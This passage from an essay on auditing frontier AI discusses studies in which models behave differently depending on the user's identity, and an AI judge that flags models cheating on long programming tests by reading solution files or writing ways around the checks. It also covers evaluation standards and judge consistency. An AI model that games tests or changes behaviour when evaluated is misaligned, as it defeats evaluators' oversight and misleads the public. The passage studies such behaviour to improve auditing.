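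This complicates audits because safety researchers are among the people most likely to test a model. An evaluator who leaves her own email address in the settings may get slightly different behaviour from what the public gets. Reading the model's reasoning is unlikely to reveal the difference. An AI judge found explicit mentions of the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials, and most newer models mentioned it less often than older ones.

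A standard could require every evaluator to use the same invented user. The results would be comparable, but the tests could miss behaviour that appears only with a real and important person. A fixed list of real names would not solve this either. When Zhong and colleagues repeated the study on another model, GLM-5.2, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect and Askell came 45th. An evaluator has to decide who the model should think it is talking to, based on the danger she has in mind. For example, to test whether a model would manipulate a powerful person, she may need to make it believe it is talking to one.

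The study covered a narrow set of tasks, and Zhong and colleagues did not find the changes obviously harmful. They do not know why the models behave this way. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field" (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026).

### Why evaluators need some common methods

If small choices can change a result this much, figures from evaluators who choose differently can't be compared. Suppose one evaluator counts cheating as failure and gives Model A a time horizon of 11 hours, while another discards attempts that involved cheating and gives Model B 30 hours. A reader can't tell from these figures which model is more capable. A rule requiring both evaluators to report the results under every treatment of cheating would solve this with little extra work, and each evaluator could still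 say which figure she trusted.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, reports in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that the field has no technical standards, so evaluators design and analyse their studies inconsistently and their results are difficult to compare. The Forum wants evaluators to standardise how they conduct, document and report assessments, and to develop shared tests that work across different models.

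The report also distinguishes kinds of work that need different amounts of standardisation. An evaluator who repeats a developer's own test to see whether the result holds needs the exact questions, settings and scoring rules. By following them closely, she can discover a mistake in the original work or a result that changes with a slight rewording. An evaluator may also look for dangers using her own methods. A fixed procedure would defeat much of the purpose of that search, since the developer may have missed the danger by using the usual methods.

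A third kind of work is reviewing the developer's whole argument that a model is safe. The Forum says that such reviews vary with the reviewer's expertise. For example, some reviewers may not notice that a developer has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. A standard could list common errors of this kind for every reviewer to look for, which would help weaker reviewers without hindering stronger ones much.

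The Forum's members are the companies that evaluators examine, so they have reasons to want predictable tests. The companies could prepare for such tests, and a standard might protect them from an evaluator with an unusual and inconvenient idea. But the problem the Forum describes is real, as METR's three figures for one model show.

### How much freedom to give a judge

Some evaluators have tried to write rules for the judgement itself. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of very long programming tasks, used an AI judge to look for cheating in 1,300 runs. The judge gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1, with honest work scoring about 0. A run scores about 0.3 if the model takes what looks like a first step towards an exploit, such as reading a solution file, and at least 0.85 if the finished work contains a deliberate way around the checks.

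These anchors make the judge's decisions easier to compare and dispute, but cases that fall between them are still difficult. A model might write a way around the checks, delete it and then solve the problem honestly, and somebody has to decide whether that attempt should count.

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested how much such rulings vary with the adjudicator's freedom. He borrowed his methods from wargaming, where referees have long had to decide whether a move succeeds without a correct answer to consult. He used 378 actions from nine runs of an exercise about the attack on Hugging Face. For each action, a player stated the chance of success and gave arguments for and against, and the roll of a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept each action's roll the same and changed only how the adjudicator set the number the player had to reach.

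Under the fixed rule, the target was:

target = (100 − stated percentage chance) / 5 + 1, rounded to a whole number

A stated chance of 60 per cent gave a target of 9. The rule then adjusted the roll by up to three points according to the balance of arguments. In Epstein's example, a player rolled 10, the rule added 2, and the action succeeded with a total of 12. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as judge and could set the target freely, it set 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same action failed on the same roll.

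He then ran two AI judges again on the same actions to see how often they contradicted themselves.

| How the judge ruled | Outcomes that changed, Claude Opus 5 | Outcomes that changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Started from the rule's target and adjusted it | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Set the target freely | 15.9% | 13.5% |

The fixed rule always gives the same result for the same case. With free judgement, running the same judge twice changed nearly as many outcomes as replacing it with a judge from another company. Judges given the rule's number as a starting point were much more consistent, even though Opus 5 kept that number in only 16.4 per cent of cases. They were in a similar position to the warehouse inspector who has a score but may override it.

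A regulator who compares only pass rates can miss these differences. A panel of four AI judges passed only eight more of the 378 actions than the fixed rule did, but the two disagreed on 40. The panel passed 24 actions that the rule failed, and failed 16 that the rule passed.

Consistency is a poor reason to prefer the fixed rule, because the rule's target depends on what the player claims. Claiming a 90 per cent chance of success instead of 60 would lower the target from 9 to 3. The players in this exercise followed scripts, so none of them exploited this, but a developer whose own claims set the pass mark for its model would have an incentive to make optimistic ones.

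Epstein measured how much rulings change, not which ones are right. He expected judges with a starting number to vary less, so the useful finding is how much less. His paper has not been peer reviewed, he used his own organisation's exercise, and he accepts that he has not yet shown that AI tests graded against written criteria behave the same way. He recommends that evaluators publish a statement of how they graded the work, how often the judge gave different rulings on the same work, and how many rulings support each conclusion. One published finding from the exercise depended on only 15 rulings. A generalist could check that such a statement exists, and other evaluators could use it to challenge the result.

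### Turning experts' reasoning into written standards

An AI judge needs good criteria as well as the right amount of freedom. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tried to get these criteria from experts. They showed experienced professionals particular AI responses and asked what they had noticed in each one, what they had compared it with, and what would have changed their minds. Such questions can draw out what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that people could state but haven't.

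The researchers turned the interviews into written standards. Other experts then used the standards to label a set of examples, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Engineers adjusted an AI judge to match these labels as closely as they could, then tested it on new examples.

The researchers tried this on AI answers about the news. Two experts working separately agreed well on what type of source an answer cited, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement was 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral and 0.65 on which way a biased answer leaned, just below the researchers' minimum of 0.67. The AI judge also matched the experts' agreed labels well, scoring 0.81 for type of source and 0.86 for neutrality on a measure that has a maximum of 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

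Experts' reasoning seems to have helped. The researchers compared their judge with two that AI coding agents had built from a short description of the task. At picking out bad sources, their judge's agreement with the experts was 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the other two. The comparison favours the researchers' judge, because engineers had adjusted it using experts' labels and the other two were built without any. Still, it does show that a capable AI system did not work out the experts' standards for itself.

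The judge was less successful with whole answers. When it ranked them by the overall quality of their sources, the correlation with the experts' ranking was only 0.37. An answer can cite several respectable sources and still be poor, and classifying each source correctly may not reveal this.

Written standards can also hide disagreement. When a larger group of experts could not agree on a case, they decided it by majority vote. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that this may remove ambiguity that matters, and that another panel of equally good experts might have set different standards. A safety auditor would want to know if three of seven biologists thought a model was dangerous, even if the recorded label was "safe".

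Goldfarb and several of his colleagues work for Forum AI, the company that developed the method, and they have not yet tried it on dangerous capabilities. News is probably an easier subject because the types of source change slowly, whereas a new model may cheat in a way that no expert has seen and no standard describes. The method also has to start again with new experts in each field, so it still depends on a supply of the specialists whose judgement it is meant to spread.

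### Who will be able to judge

The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that few experts combined deep knowledge of a risk with the skill to draw out what a model can do. For example, a programmer who can get a model's best work from it may miss a dangerous answer about viruses, while a biologist may lack the programmer's skill with the model. The Forum described systems for qualifying and accrediting evaluators as still at an early stage.

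Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching the development team's, role for role. He argued that the team can't audit a specialist's work if none of its members understand it. He also said that auditors need access to staff more than to documents, because a million documents may be as useless to them as none.

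AI judges could help a small number of experts cover more test runs. Nobody can carefully read 1,300 long runs, but an expert could read the 50 that an AI judge flags as most suspicious. She should also read some that it passed, to learn what it misses.

Accountants may face a similar change sooner. Power (2026), in *Auditability in the digital age*, argues that auditors will have to use algorithms because the organisations they audit do. He warns that an audit could become one more app attached to the client's systems, with evidence no longer independent of the client. At the extreme, the human auditor would become the "de-skilled" curator of models and their decisions. Power calls these ideas provocations, and he writes about auditing in general, not the testing of frontier AI.

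Evaluators of frontier AI could still end up in that position. If an AI judge settles all the clear cases of cheating, a new evaluator may never read enough ordinary runs to recognise a strange one. Her evidence may also lack independence if the judge comes from the company whose model she is testing. Epstein cites research in which AI judges tended to prefer text they had written.

But this prediction that evaluators will lose their skill is inferred from other professions, where the evidence was thin. In a field as new as AI evaluation, a greater danger may be that evaluators never acquire the skill, because clients start buying automated tests before enough people have learned to do the work by hand.

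An organisation that employs evaluators could check for a loss of skill by keeping a private set of runs, some with cheating planted by its staff, and asking new evaluators each year to find the cheating without an AI judge. If later recruits did worse than earlier ones had at the same stage, that would be evidence of a loss, provided the organisation had not changed whom it hired. The exercise would also train the recruits, because they would learn at once which cases they had missed. The organisation would need to add new kinds of cheating as they appeared in models, and keep enough old runs to compare one year with another.
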